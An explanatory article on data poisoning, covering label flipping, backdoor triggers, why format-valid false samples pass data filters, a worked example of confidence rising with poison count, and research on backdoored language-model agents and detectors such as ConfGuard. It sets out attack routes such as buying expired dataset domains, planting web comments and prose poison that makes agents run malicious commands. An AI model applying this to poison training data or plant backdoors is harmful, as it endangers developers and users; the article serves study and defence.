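# How poisoned training samples become confident model behaviour as their number grows

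## What is a poisoned training sample, and what does the model's confidence measure?

In a data poisoning attack, someone gets false or malicious samples into a machine learning model's training data, and the developer then trains on them as usual. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples". A poisoned sample is one that an attacker has added or altered to change what the model learns. Poisoned samples are deliberate, unlike label noise, which is the accidental mislabelling found in most large datasets, but the training procedure treats the two alike.

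The two kinds of attack that matter most here are label flipping and backdoors. Label flipping gives training inputs the wrong labels without changing the inputs themselves. A backdoor attack teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

### Training, loss and confidence

Suppose a messaging service has a filter that labels each incoming message malicious or benign. To build the filter, the developer collects 10,000 past messages and has reviewers label them. Each message with its label is a training sample.

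In the simplest design, the filter turns a message into numbers, such as how often each word occurs. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score *z*. A fixed formula then converts the score into a probability:

p(malicious) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 4 gives about 0.98, and a score of −4 gives about 0.02. The remaining probability goes to "benign". A deep neural network replaces the weighted sum with many layers of computation, but a classifier still outputs a list of probabilities, one per label. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoor poisoning of neural networks, describes image classifiers this way.

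Training sets the model's weights using the loss, which measures how badly the current weights do on a sample. For filters of this kind, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the sample's label. If a message is labelled "malicious" and the model gives that label a probability of 0.98, the loss is 0.02. If the same message is labelled "benign", which the model gives a probability of only 0.02, the loss is 3.9. Training adds up the losses over all samples and changes the weights in small steps to reduce the total. *Logistic regression*, an EPFL course page, describes this as picking the parameters that "make the observed labels as probable as possible". Data poisoning depends on the fact that the observed labels are the ones recorded in the training set, even when they are wrong.

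The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the classifier gives each of its two labels a probability of 0.5. It labels messages on one side malicious and those on the other benign. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can set the filter to block a message only when its probability of being malicious is at least 0.9. This changes which messages the filter blocks but not the probabilities the classifier gives them, whereas poisoning changes the probabilities themselves.

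Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to an output. If the filter assigns a message a 0.98 probability of being "malicious", its confidence in that label is 98%. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the "label" is the token that follows in the training text. The model's confidence in a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

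### A flipped label and a backdoor in the filter

In label flipping, an attacker who wants a certain kind of fraudulent message to get through a filter gets copies of such messages into the training data with the label "benign", leaving their text unchanged. Bursztein (2018), drawing on his work on abuse at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam" to shift the boundary the filter had learned. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Each such report is a flipped label if the filter trains on it.

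To create a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to some malicious training messages and labels them "benign". The trigger can be any pattern that ordinary messages rarely contain. The attacker hopes that the filter will pass malicious messages with the trigger and still catch the rest. The attacker has to tamper with the training data and later put the trigger in the message they send. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both.

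| Training sample | Trigger in the text | Correct label | Label on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, malicious | no | malicious | malicious |
| Clean, benign | no | benign | benign |
| Flipped label | no | malicious | benign |
| Backdoored | yes | malicious | benign |

Some backdoor attacks, called "clean-label" attacks, use poisoned samples that carry the trigger and a correct label. According to NIST, they typically need more poisoned samples to work than attacks that use wrong labels.

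All four rows of the table are format-valid, meaning that they pass every structural check: the fields are present, the label is one of the two allowed names, and the length is within limits. These checks do not test whether the label is right. The training set probably also contains many similar fraudulent messages labelled "malicious". These are contradicting samples, clean samples similar enough to the poisoned ones to train the model towards the opposite answer, and they counteract the flipped sample's effect on the weights.

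### Measuring an attack

Researchers judge a poisoned model by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without any trigger, that the model labels correctly. If the filter labels 9,850 of 10,000 such messages correctly, its clean accuracy is 98.5%. Attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. To measure it for the backdoor, researchers take malicious messages that were not in the training data, add the trigger, and count how many the filter labels benign. If it labels 970 of 1,000 benign, the attack success rate is 97%. Flipped labels involve no trigger, so the attacked inputs are the kind of message the attacker wants to get through. If the attacker only wants to make the filter worse in general, researchers measure the attack's success by the fall in clean accuracy.

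Even an unpoisoned filter would let some triggered messages through, so the attack success rate does not start from zero. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports this baseline for two pairs of image classes. A model trained with entirely clean labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, because dogs and cats look alike. An attack success rate of 10% would therefore be 9.9 percentage points above the baseline for trucks, but only 3.9 points above it for dogs.

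A backdoor can also succeed without lowering clean accuracy, as Khan and Abusaqer (2026) found in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, using small classifiers of handwritten digits. When they gave random wrong labels to 5% of the training images, the clean accuracy of a logistic regression model (the simple kind of model described above) fell from 90.1% to 87.7%. When they used the same 5% for a backdoor, clean accuracy stayed at 90.1%, and the model gave the attacker's label to 98.6% of the triggered images. A developer who checked only clean accuracy might have noticed the random labels but would have missed the backdoor.

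In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) measured success on network traffic records, using the same two labels as the message filter. They put a trigger into 10 of 2,000 labelled records and marked those 10 benign. Two models then classified 95.9% and 99.7% of malicious records with the trigger as benign. These models read the labelled examples when they make a prediction and do not adjust their weights to fit them, so the result concerns poisoned reference data and is only indirect evidence about training.

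### Three meanings of "low-confidence", and what "trusted" means

People call a training sample "low-confidence" for three different reasons, and the differences matter for poisoning.

"Low-confidence" mainly means, and from here on will always mean, that the model gives the sample's label a low probability. For example, a filter trained on clean data gives the label "benign" a probability of 0.02 for the fraudulent message. Whether a sample is low-confidence depends on the model and its stage of training. Before any training, the same filter would have given both labels about 0.5. After training on enough similar poison, it may give "benign" 0.98, so the sample is no longer low-confidence, even though the sample itself hasn't changed. Repetition has this effect because each similar sample changes the weights slightly, and these changes add up.

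Sometimes people mean instead that a sample is weak evidence on its own, which can be the case even when the sample is true and unsurprising. SpamBayes, an email filter popular in the 2000s, treated samples this way. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, explains that the filter scored each word by mixing a prior guess with the word's record in the training mail, and that the record counted for more when more messages contained the word. If the prior is 0.5 and has the weight of one message, a word that has occurred in a single message, a spam, scores 0.75, and a word that has occurred in nine messages, all spam, scores 0.95.

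A sample can also be called "low-confidence" because a machine assigned its label with low certainty. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tested a spam filter that retrained on every message it had just classified, using its own classification as the label. The labels did not record whether a classification was narrow or certain. This kind of low-confidence sample can arise without an attacker, and a label flipped by a person does not count as one.

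An output is "trusted" when the system acts on it without another check. SpamBayes by default called a message spam if its score was above 0.9, legitimate if it was at or below 0.15, and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues point out that people rarely if ever look in their spam folder, so a score above 0.9 was in effect trusted, while a person might still check an "unsure" message. An attacker facing such a system gains little by pushing a message just over the decision boundary, because the score has to reach the range where nobody looks again. Gmail, as Bursztein describes it, combined several classifiers with a reputation system for senders, so a single model's output was not trusted in this sense, however confident it was.

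High confidence means that an output agrees well with the training data, but the output may still be false. Introductory courses often don't make this distinction. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains a spam score of 0.75 as a 75% likelihood that the email is spam, which is reasonable if the training labels are right and new mail resembles the old. But a poisoned filter can give a fraudulent message a score of 0.99 for "benign" in full agreement with its training data. Gu and colleagues poisoned a traffic-sign detector to respond to a yellow sticky note as a trigger. When they photographed a real stop sign near their office with the note on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

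### Poison count and poison share

The poison count is the number of poisoned samples in the training data. The poison share is the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. With 100 poisoned messages among 10,000, the count is 100 and the share is 1%. If the training data grows to a million messages and the attacker adds no more poisoned ones, the count is still 100 but the share drops to 0.01%. To keep the share at 1%, the attacker would need 10,000 poisoned messages. Researchers disagree about whether the count or the share decides if an attack works, and the answer matters to anyone who trains on very large datasets.

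The poisoned share of a training set also depends on whether it is measured in messages or tokens. Nelson and colleagues added 204 attack emails to 10,000 others, so the attack emails made up 2% of the messages. But each one held a long list of common words, and in one version of the attack they contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail together, or about 86% of the total.

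### Where the two attacks came from

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, though the date depends a little on what one counts. Graham-Cumming's article from February of that year already cites a 2004 technical report that describes adding common English words to the spam used to train a filter. In one test, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%. People disagreed at the time about whether spam filters could be poisoned at all, and Graham-Cumming noticed that opinions depended on which products people sold. His own attack needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam emails delivered, and he concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". Two years later, Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes useless to most users with 101 messages, 1% of its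 training set. Their attack emails were correctly labelled as spam but taught the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, so this was neither label flipping nor a backdoor.

Label flipping became a deliberate, optimised attack somewhat later. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, traces it to work from 2012 that computed which labels an attacker should flip to do the most harm. Backdoor poisoning followed in 2017, when Gu and colleagues used sticky notes on stop signs as triggers. Across three different stickers, their poisoned detectors misclassified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of an unpoisoned detector's.

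## Why does a correctly formatted false sample get through?

Developers of large models discard most of the web pages they collect, usually because a page is broken, repetitive or badly written. A false sample may have none of these faults, and almost no step before training checks whether a sample is true.

The fraudulent message that an attacker has labelled "benign" goes through roughly the steps below, though developers order and combine them differently.

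| Step | What the developer tests | What the developer does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | whether the source is on the list and the download worked | who wrote the content, and whether it has changed since someone last looked |
| Parsing | whether software can turn the file into text or fields | what the text means |
| Field and label checks | whether every field is there and the label is an allowed name | whether the label is right for this input |
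| Duplicate removal | whether the sample copies another one | whether differently worded samples repeat one falsehood |
| Quality filtering | length, language, repetition, style | whether the claims are true |
| Mixing | how much each source contributes | which samples within a source are false |

Filters built to find poison would come on top of these steps.

### How outsiders reach the data

Spammers reached Gmail's training data by reporting their own mail as "not spam", which any user can do. Reaching the training data of a large image or language model looks harder, and for years most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could do it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested this assumption on ten image datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

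A large image dataset is often only a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired. Anyone can buy such a domain and serve a different image, which then enters the training data under the old caption. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Researchers bought a few expired domains, served no images and counted the requests. Over six months they saw more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of cases.

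Text from Wikipedia has a similar weakness. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site. If a false edit is on the page when Wikipedia takes the snapshot, it stays in the snapshot even after an editor removes it from the live page.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had bought domains to poison a dataset. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted cryptographic checksums, which let users verify that an image is the same file the maintainer saw. A checksum doesn't help if the image was already false when the maintainer saw it.

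Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, uses web text. In post-training, developers then train the model on smaller sets of conversations and solved tasks. They usually choose this data more carefully, but outsiders can tamper with some of it too. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, from the software company ServiceNow, describes an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that developers trust. Developers also train agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on recordings of other agents using live websites. An attacker who plants instructions on such a site can make the recorded agent misbehave, and the recording becomes a poisoned sample.

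*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November post on Microsoft's security blog, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) can both let an attacker run code on a user's machine. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies poisoned checkpoints. The attacker fine-tunes an open model on poisoned data and publishes it for others to download, perhaps advertised as better at some task. The people who use it never see the poisoned samples, so they cannot catch them by checking their own training data.

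### What makes a sample valid

A program that checks the format of a labelled table like the message filter's would reject the misspelled label "bening" but accept "benign" on a fraudulent message. To check whether a label is correct, the program would already need the correct label, and the developer would then have little reason to collect labels. A second reviewer can check some rows by hand, but Carlini and colleagues note that checking every sample this way is infeasible for a web dataset with billions of samples.

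A chat dataset has more structure. Syros and colleagues represent each conversation as a sequence of messages from the system, the user and the assistant, with separate fields for the assistant's reasoning and tool calls. A tool call is an instruction to outside software, such as "search these files". A valid tool call names an available tool and gives it arguments of the right type.

The poison's position in the conversation also matters. In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer computes the loss only on the assistant's messages and uses the rest as context, so the model learns to produce a false statement if it appears in the assistant's reply but not if it appears in a user's message. Correct form matters again when people use the model. The software around an agent cannot run a malformed tool call, but it runs a well-formed malicious one as it would a harmless one.

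Web text supplies its own labels, token by token, so a false sentence always has matching labels. A page mainly has to contain text that software can extract, but even this requirement excludes some poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an attacker could poison web data by buying advertisements. The researchers checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive from which developers take much of their training text. They found no text advertisements, so an attacker who bought advertising would poison nothing, however convincing the text. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, and the advertisements load later, in the reader's browser. Even when the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate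 frames whose text does not become part of the page.

### How much poison the filters remove

Comments under articles are a better route because they are usually part of the page's own text. Graf and colleagues estimated how many false comments would reach a training set. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments on saved pages with poison written as short questions and answers. They then ran the pages through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

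Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Next came simple rules that remove pages from blocked sites and pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Only 28.8% of the pages with comments passed these rules. A filter for English text passed 40.4% of the remaining pages, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of those. Together the three filters let through 5.5%. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends with poison in the training data is then:

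0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. The true number may well be higher, because the 3.4% includes every page with comments, and many sites accept comments only from people with an account. In another count by the same researchers, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let anyone comment. For an attacker without accounts, the chance would be nearer 0.03%. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

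The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but rarely because of the poison. Only 5.5% of the poisoned pages passed, compared with 7.2% when Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, a difference they did not consider significant. The filters score whole pages, and a comment is a small part of a page. A page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored almost 300 times the quality classifier's threshold. The researchers also had a language model reword comments over several rounds, telling it which ones had passed, but this did not significantly raise the pass rate.

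Duplicate removal made no difference either, presumably because it compared whole documents, and the same comment under two articles doesn't make the articles duplicates. But each row in the message filter's table is a single message, so duplicate removal would reduce an attacker's 100 identical copies of a fraudulent message to one. It would keep all 100 if they were worded differently, unless the developer also searched for near-duplicates.

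Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This removes far more poison than the other steps do, but only certain kinds. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of poison in pages that had passed every filter, had a model paraphrase the pages, and checked what was left.

| What the attacker planted | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters as the answer to a question | 1.2% |
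| A word-for-word repetition of the question | 1.0% |
| A rare string used as a trigger | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer that followed this trigger | 70.0% |
| A plain claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing is supposed to keep the meaning of a text and drop whatever looks like noise. It would therefore break many backdoors triggered by a rare string of odd characters, but it would leave most plain misinformation in place, because a false claim in fluent English is part of the text's meaning.

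### The weight of an accepted sample

In the last step, mixing, the developer decides how much of each source to use. Developers often use more of a source they consider good, for example by training the model on it several times. The model then also trains on any poison in that source several times.

After these checks, training normally gives every sample the same weight. The fraudulent message with the flipped label counts as much in the total loss as any correctly labelled one, regardless of who supplied it or how implausible it is. A developer could give suspicious samples less weight, but would first have to identify them, and a sample that has passed every check gives little reason for suspicion. Language model training usually sums the loss over tokens, so a long false document counts for more than a short one.

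According to NYU Langone, an academic medical centre in New York, a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* found that corrupting as little as 0.001% of a language model's training data with medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The centre's summary attributes this weakness to the models' dependence on unverified text from the internet. This kind of misinformation needs no trigger, because the attacker only wants the model to repeat it.

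### Poison as prose and poison as chat transcripts

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that an attacker who wants a language model to misbehave in conversation does much better by planting ordinary prose than by planting conversations.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models. Each model learned from 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. The researchers then turned each model into an agent that answers requests with commands for the user's computer. This post-training used only clean data and consisted of fine-tuning on about 140,000 examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for correct solutions to command-line tasks. The backdoor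 was meant to make the finished agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

For some models, the poison took the form of chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. An outside attacker doesn't know which chat template (the markers that separate the speakers' turns) the developer will use later, so the researchers used 32 public templates and left out the one for the finished agent. For other models, the poison took the form of ordinary documents, such as forum answers, that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact.

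The experiments also compared a rare string, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads, with a kind of file path that can appear in a user's own request. The file paths used in the test did not appear in the poisoned samples, so a model could not succeed by memorising them.

The researchers had the agent answer each of about 1,000 test requests 32 times. Their headline figure counts the attack on a request as successful if at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. They argue that this measure suits an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, with many users. Someone who makes a single request faces the lower single-try rate. The table gives both figures at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs.

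| Form of poison and trigger | 0.6B model: 32 tries / one try | 1.7B model: 32 tries / one try | 4B model: 32 tries / one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, file path | 13.1% / 0.7% | 51.9% / 10.9% | 92.7% / 50.9% |
| Prose, rare string | 2.1% / 0.1% | 4.0% / 0.4% | 10.5% / 1.8% |
| Transcripts, file path | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 3.2% / 0.1% |
| Transcripts, rare string | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

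With prose poison and a file path as the trigger, the 4B agent issued the malicious command about half the time on a single try. With the rare string as the trigger, it did so only 1.8% of the time, and those successes came from a minority of requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% of requests would produce the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

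Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, but individual runs varied widely. The three 1.7B models with prose poison and the file-path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% in 32 tries. Graf and colleagues, who planted brand preferences without a trigger, found instead that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning.

Models trained without the poison never issued the command, so the poison caused the behaviour. Poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did as well on standard benchmarks as clean models. After pretraining, the 4B models averaged 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without.

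Most of the backdoors showed little effect until fine-tuning. With prose poison and the file-path trigger, the 1.7B model's success rate in 32 tries rose from 2.9% after pretraining to 55.9% after fine-tuning on clean data, then barely changed in the later stages. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format used for the requests. Clean fine-tuning teaches it to answer requests with commands, which also lets it act on the poison. The 4B model is a partial exception, averaging 30.2% before fine-tuning. Its three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, so at least one model could already produce the command without having learned the format.

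The reason prose did better is less certain. Hu and colleagues suggest that transcripts teach the model a way of replying, which the clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite, while prose teaches it a supposed fact that those conversations don't contradict. They did not test this explanation directly. They also did not test transcripts in the agent's own template, which might have worked better.

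An outside attacker's poison has to fit the format in which the developer takes in data, which for a web corpus means readable text. It doesn't have to match the format in which people will use the model, because the developer's own fine-tuning carries over what the model learned from that text. Prose is also harder to filter out than transcripts, which contain conspicuous chat markers. However, Hu and colleagues added their poison to FineWeb after its makers had filtered it, so their results don't show whether the poison would have passed the filters.

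The researchers also tried smaller amounts of poison, with only one training run for each amount. For the 4B model with prose poison and the rare string, success in 32 tries fell from 20.0% at a poison share of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01% (50,000 documents), then was 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The researchers attribute the slight rise to chance, and 1.4% is only 14 of 1,000 requests. A 1.7B model with 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller corpus, a share of 0.025%, reached 20.8%. That is five times the average for models of its size at 0.1%, so single runs like these don't show reliably how success depends on the amount of poison. Five further models, of all three sizes, had only 250 poisoned documents each, and none issued the command in any test after fine-tuning.

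## How does repetition turn a doubted label into a confident prediction?

Training on a poisoned sample raises the probability the model assigns to the sample's given label, as training on any other sample does. The increase depends on how low the probability was before and on how many other samples move the same weights in the same direction.

### The push from one sample

In the earlier example, an attacker labelled a fraudulent message "benign". The filter's score in favour of "benign" is also called the log-odds of that label, and the filter uses it to compute *p*, the probability that the message is benign. For example, log-odds of −4 give a probability of 1.8%.

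The loss on the message is −ln p. If the score rises by a tiny amount, p rises by p(1 − p) times that amount, and the loss falls by 1/p times the rise in p. Multiplying the two gives:

fall in loss per unit of score = (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in proportion to this number, so 1 − p measures how hard the sample pushes.

The push is 0.982 when the filter gives the label a probability of 1.8%, 0.5 at 50%, and 0.018 at 98.2%. The mislabelled message, at 1.8%, therefore pushes about 55 times as hard as a correctly labelled one at 98.2%. But an attacker gains little by choosing an even less plausible label, because the push can never exceed 1. A label with a probability of one in a million pushes only about 2% harder than one at 1.8%.

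The same rule holds for language models, which have one score for every token in their vocabulary. Training raises the score of the token that comes next in the text in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its own probability.

Training changes the score only by changing weights. The push on each weight is 1 − p times the value of the feature that the weight multiplies, so the weight of a word that isn't in the message doesn't change. The developer multiplies the push by a small number called the learning rate, which keeps each step small. Suppose this rate is 0.1, the message contains one unusual feature with a value of 1, and all other weights stay fixed. The first step then raises the feature's weight by 0.098, and the probability of "benign" goes from 1.80% to 1.98%. The next message with the same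 feature and the same wrong label raises the weight again from its new value. The probability of "benign" for these messages reaches 50% after about 50 such steps and 90% after about 150.

### A worked example

Developers usually add a term to the loss that penalizes large weights, so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one feature. With this penalty, the final weights depend on the number of poisoned samples.

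Suppose that N poisoned messages share a feature that no clean message has, such as a trigger. Without this feature, the filter would give each of them log-odds of −4 for "benign". The feature has a weight w, which makes the log-odds w − 4. If the developer sums the loss over all samples and sets the penalty to w²/2, the part of the total that depends on w is:

L(w) = −N · ln σ(w − 4) + w²/2

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the formula that turns log-odds into a probability. Each poisoned message pushes w up with a strength of 1 − σ(w − 4), which is the same as σ(4 − w). The penalty pulls w down with a strength of w. The total is lowest where the two forces balance:

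N · σ(4 − w) = w

The left side falls as w rises and the right side grows, so there is exactly one solution for each N. Solving the equation numerically gives these values:

| Poison count N | Weight w | Log-odds of "benign" | Confidence in "benign" | Push left per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.00 | 1.8% | – |
| 1 | 0.95 | −3.05 | 4.5% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 3.32 | −0.68 | 34% | 0.66 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
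| 10 | 4.29 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.43 |
| 50 | 5.99 | 1.99 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 250 | 7.48 | 3.48 | 97% | 0.03 |

Eight poisoned samples put the messages exactly on the decision boundary, and a ninth moves them across it. At the boundary, w = 4 and each sample pushes with a strength of one half, so the eight samples' combined push of 4 balances the penalty.

The first sample changes the log-odds more than any later one, by 0.95, but adds only 2.7 percentage points of confidence because the probability curve is almost flat at log-odds of −4. Between five and eight samples, the curve is steep and each sample adds about five points. Later samples change the log-odds less, and the 200 samples between 50 and 250 together add only nine points.

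The equation also gives the poison count that an attacker needs for a chosen confidence p:

N = (4 + ln(p / (1 − p))) / (1 − p)

This gives 62 samples for 90% confidence, about 860 for 99%, and about 10,900 for 99.9%. In this example, an attacker can cross the boundary with nine samples, but would need almost a hundred times as many if the system accepted only outputs above 99%.

The samples' effects add up only because the samples share a feature. If 250 poisoned messages each had a different unusual feature, each feature's weight would be learned from just one sample. The filter would give "benign" a probability of 4.5% on each of the 250 messages, and still only 1.8% on a new fraudulent message with none of these features.

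The exact numbers depend on the penalty. Without a penalty, a higher w would always reduce the loss, so even a single sample could raise the predicted probability of its label close to 100% if training went on long enough. If the developer averaged the loss instead of summing it, the size of the whole training set would matter too. And if clean messages had the same feature and the correct label, they would lower w.

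Real messages also don't all start at −4. Suppose the filter learns w from the same poisoned samples, and the attacker then adds the feature to other messages. A message that starts at −2, or 12% "benign", needs three poisoned samples in the training data to cross the boundary, while one that starts at −6, or 0.2%, needs 51. So the attack success rate over many messages rises gradually, even though each message crosses at a definite point. This fits an observation in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024), which tested a defence that tries to separate poisoned images from clean ones. The attack success rate rose noticeably even when fewer than five poisoned images ended up in the supposedly clean part.

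### What the example leaves out

In the example, the feature exists before training and only its weight changes. A deep network computes its own features, and training changes these too, so a sample can affect predictions on inputs that don't look much like it. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured this spillover in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained language models on 1,320 odd short texts, one text per experiment, mixed in with ordinary training data. One text associated the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model wrote that polluted water is often muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

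Spillover was common when the model had given the text's key word a probability below about 0.1% before training on it, and there was very little above that level. The pattern appeared after a model had trained on a text just three times, 20 steps apart. To test whether the low probability was the cause, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts with the most spillover so that the sentences before the key word made it less surprising. The typical spillover then fell by 75% in one family of models and by 50% in two others, although the models still learned the original texts.

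The push of 1 − p cannot explain a threshold at 0.1%, because it is 0.999 at that probability and still 0.99 at 1%. A better explanation may be that a word that starts at 0.001% needs a much larger change in its score to become likely than one that starts at 10%. Sun and colleagues considered this explanation but found support for it in only one of the three model families, and they write that they still do not understand the mechanism. Their experiments used harmless texts and measured a side effect, so they show that improbable text can change a model quickly, but not how much poison an attack needs.

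The order of the training data matters too. The equation treats all N samples as present at once, but a language model in pretraining trains on most of its data only once or a few times, and poisoned documents may be far apart. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked the probability that a model with 7 billion parameters gave to newly inserted facts. The probability jumped right after the model trained on a fact, then declined while the model trained on other text. The model learned the fact when repeated exposures raised the probability faster than it declined between them. Poisoned samples spread over a long training run may therefore have less effect than the same number close together, and the effect of samples near the end has less time to fade.

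Finally, the example gives the poison a weight that nothing else uses, so learning the wrong label doesn't make the filter less accurate on clean messages. In a real network, clean and poisoned samples share weights, and a small network may not have room to fit both perfectly. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) reports that a small image network trained without poison had an accuracy of 89.1% on clean images. When 10% of the training images were poisoned, its accuracy was between 81.4% and 85.4%, depending on which of nine backdoor attacks was used. Limited capacity may be part of the reason, but the network also had fewer clean images to learn from.

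### Near-certain text from backdoored language models

The most direct measurements of confidence come from language models that attackers have trained to produce one fixed text. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who fine-tunes a model on 10,000 samples for three passes, with 10% of the samples poisoned with the same target text. Because the model trains on the target text 3,000 times but on each clean sample only three times, they expected it to become far more certain of the target text than of anything it normally generates.

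ConfGuard measured the probability of each token as the model wrote it. In ordinary text, several continuations are often plausible, and the probability of the likeliest token drops at those points. The attacker's text had long stretches without such drops, which the paper calls a "sequence lock". Its detector, also named ConfGuard, counts how many tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99. The count resets to zero whenever a token falls below that, and the detector stops the answer if the count goes above ten. A run of eleven such tokens has a joint probability of at least 0.99^11, or about 90%.

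Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions (SIQA and CommonsenseQA) and a set of general conversations (UltraChat). The poison share was 10%. They used five kinds of trigger, including rare words, a particular sentence structure and a biblical style. In the main experiment, the target text was a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. Each cell in the table gives two averages over the five triggers: first the share of the attacker's outputs that the detector caught, then the share of clean inputs on which it raised a false alarm.

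| Model | SIQA: caught / false alarms | UltraChat: caught / false alarms | CommonsenseQA: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The first figure covers only answers that contained the attacker's whole text, so it measures how confident the models were when the attack worked, not how often it worked. The models always picked the most likely token, so they could have produced the target text with a probability of only 60% for each token. In almost all cases, the probabilities were above 99% for long stretches, far higher than the models needed to produce the attacker's text.

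Two further tests support repetition as the cause. The researchers ran the detector on 2,000 clean samples that a Llama model had been trained on two to five times. It raised a false alarm on 0.6% to 9.0% of them on average, depending on the dataset and the target text, so a few repetitions did not usually produce a lock. They also varied the poison share with the number of passes fixed. On CommonsenseQA, the detection rate rose gradually with the share, approaching 100% at 15%. On the other two datasets, it was close to 100% at every share they tried. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller amounts of poison in CommonsenseQA were not enough to make the model near-certain, which fits the worked example. Because the poison count grew with the share, this test cannot separate their effects.

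However, confidence alone does not prove there is a backdoor. In a test with rare words as the trigger and a different target text, which recommended a website, the detector wrongly flagged 60% of clean CommonsenseQA inputs to the Qwen model. The researchers suspect that Qwen had seen these or similar questions in earlier training. The clean answers to the multiple-choice questions also all begin with the same few words, so repetition probably makes the model nearly certain of those words too.

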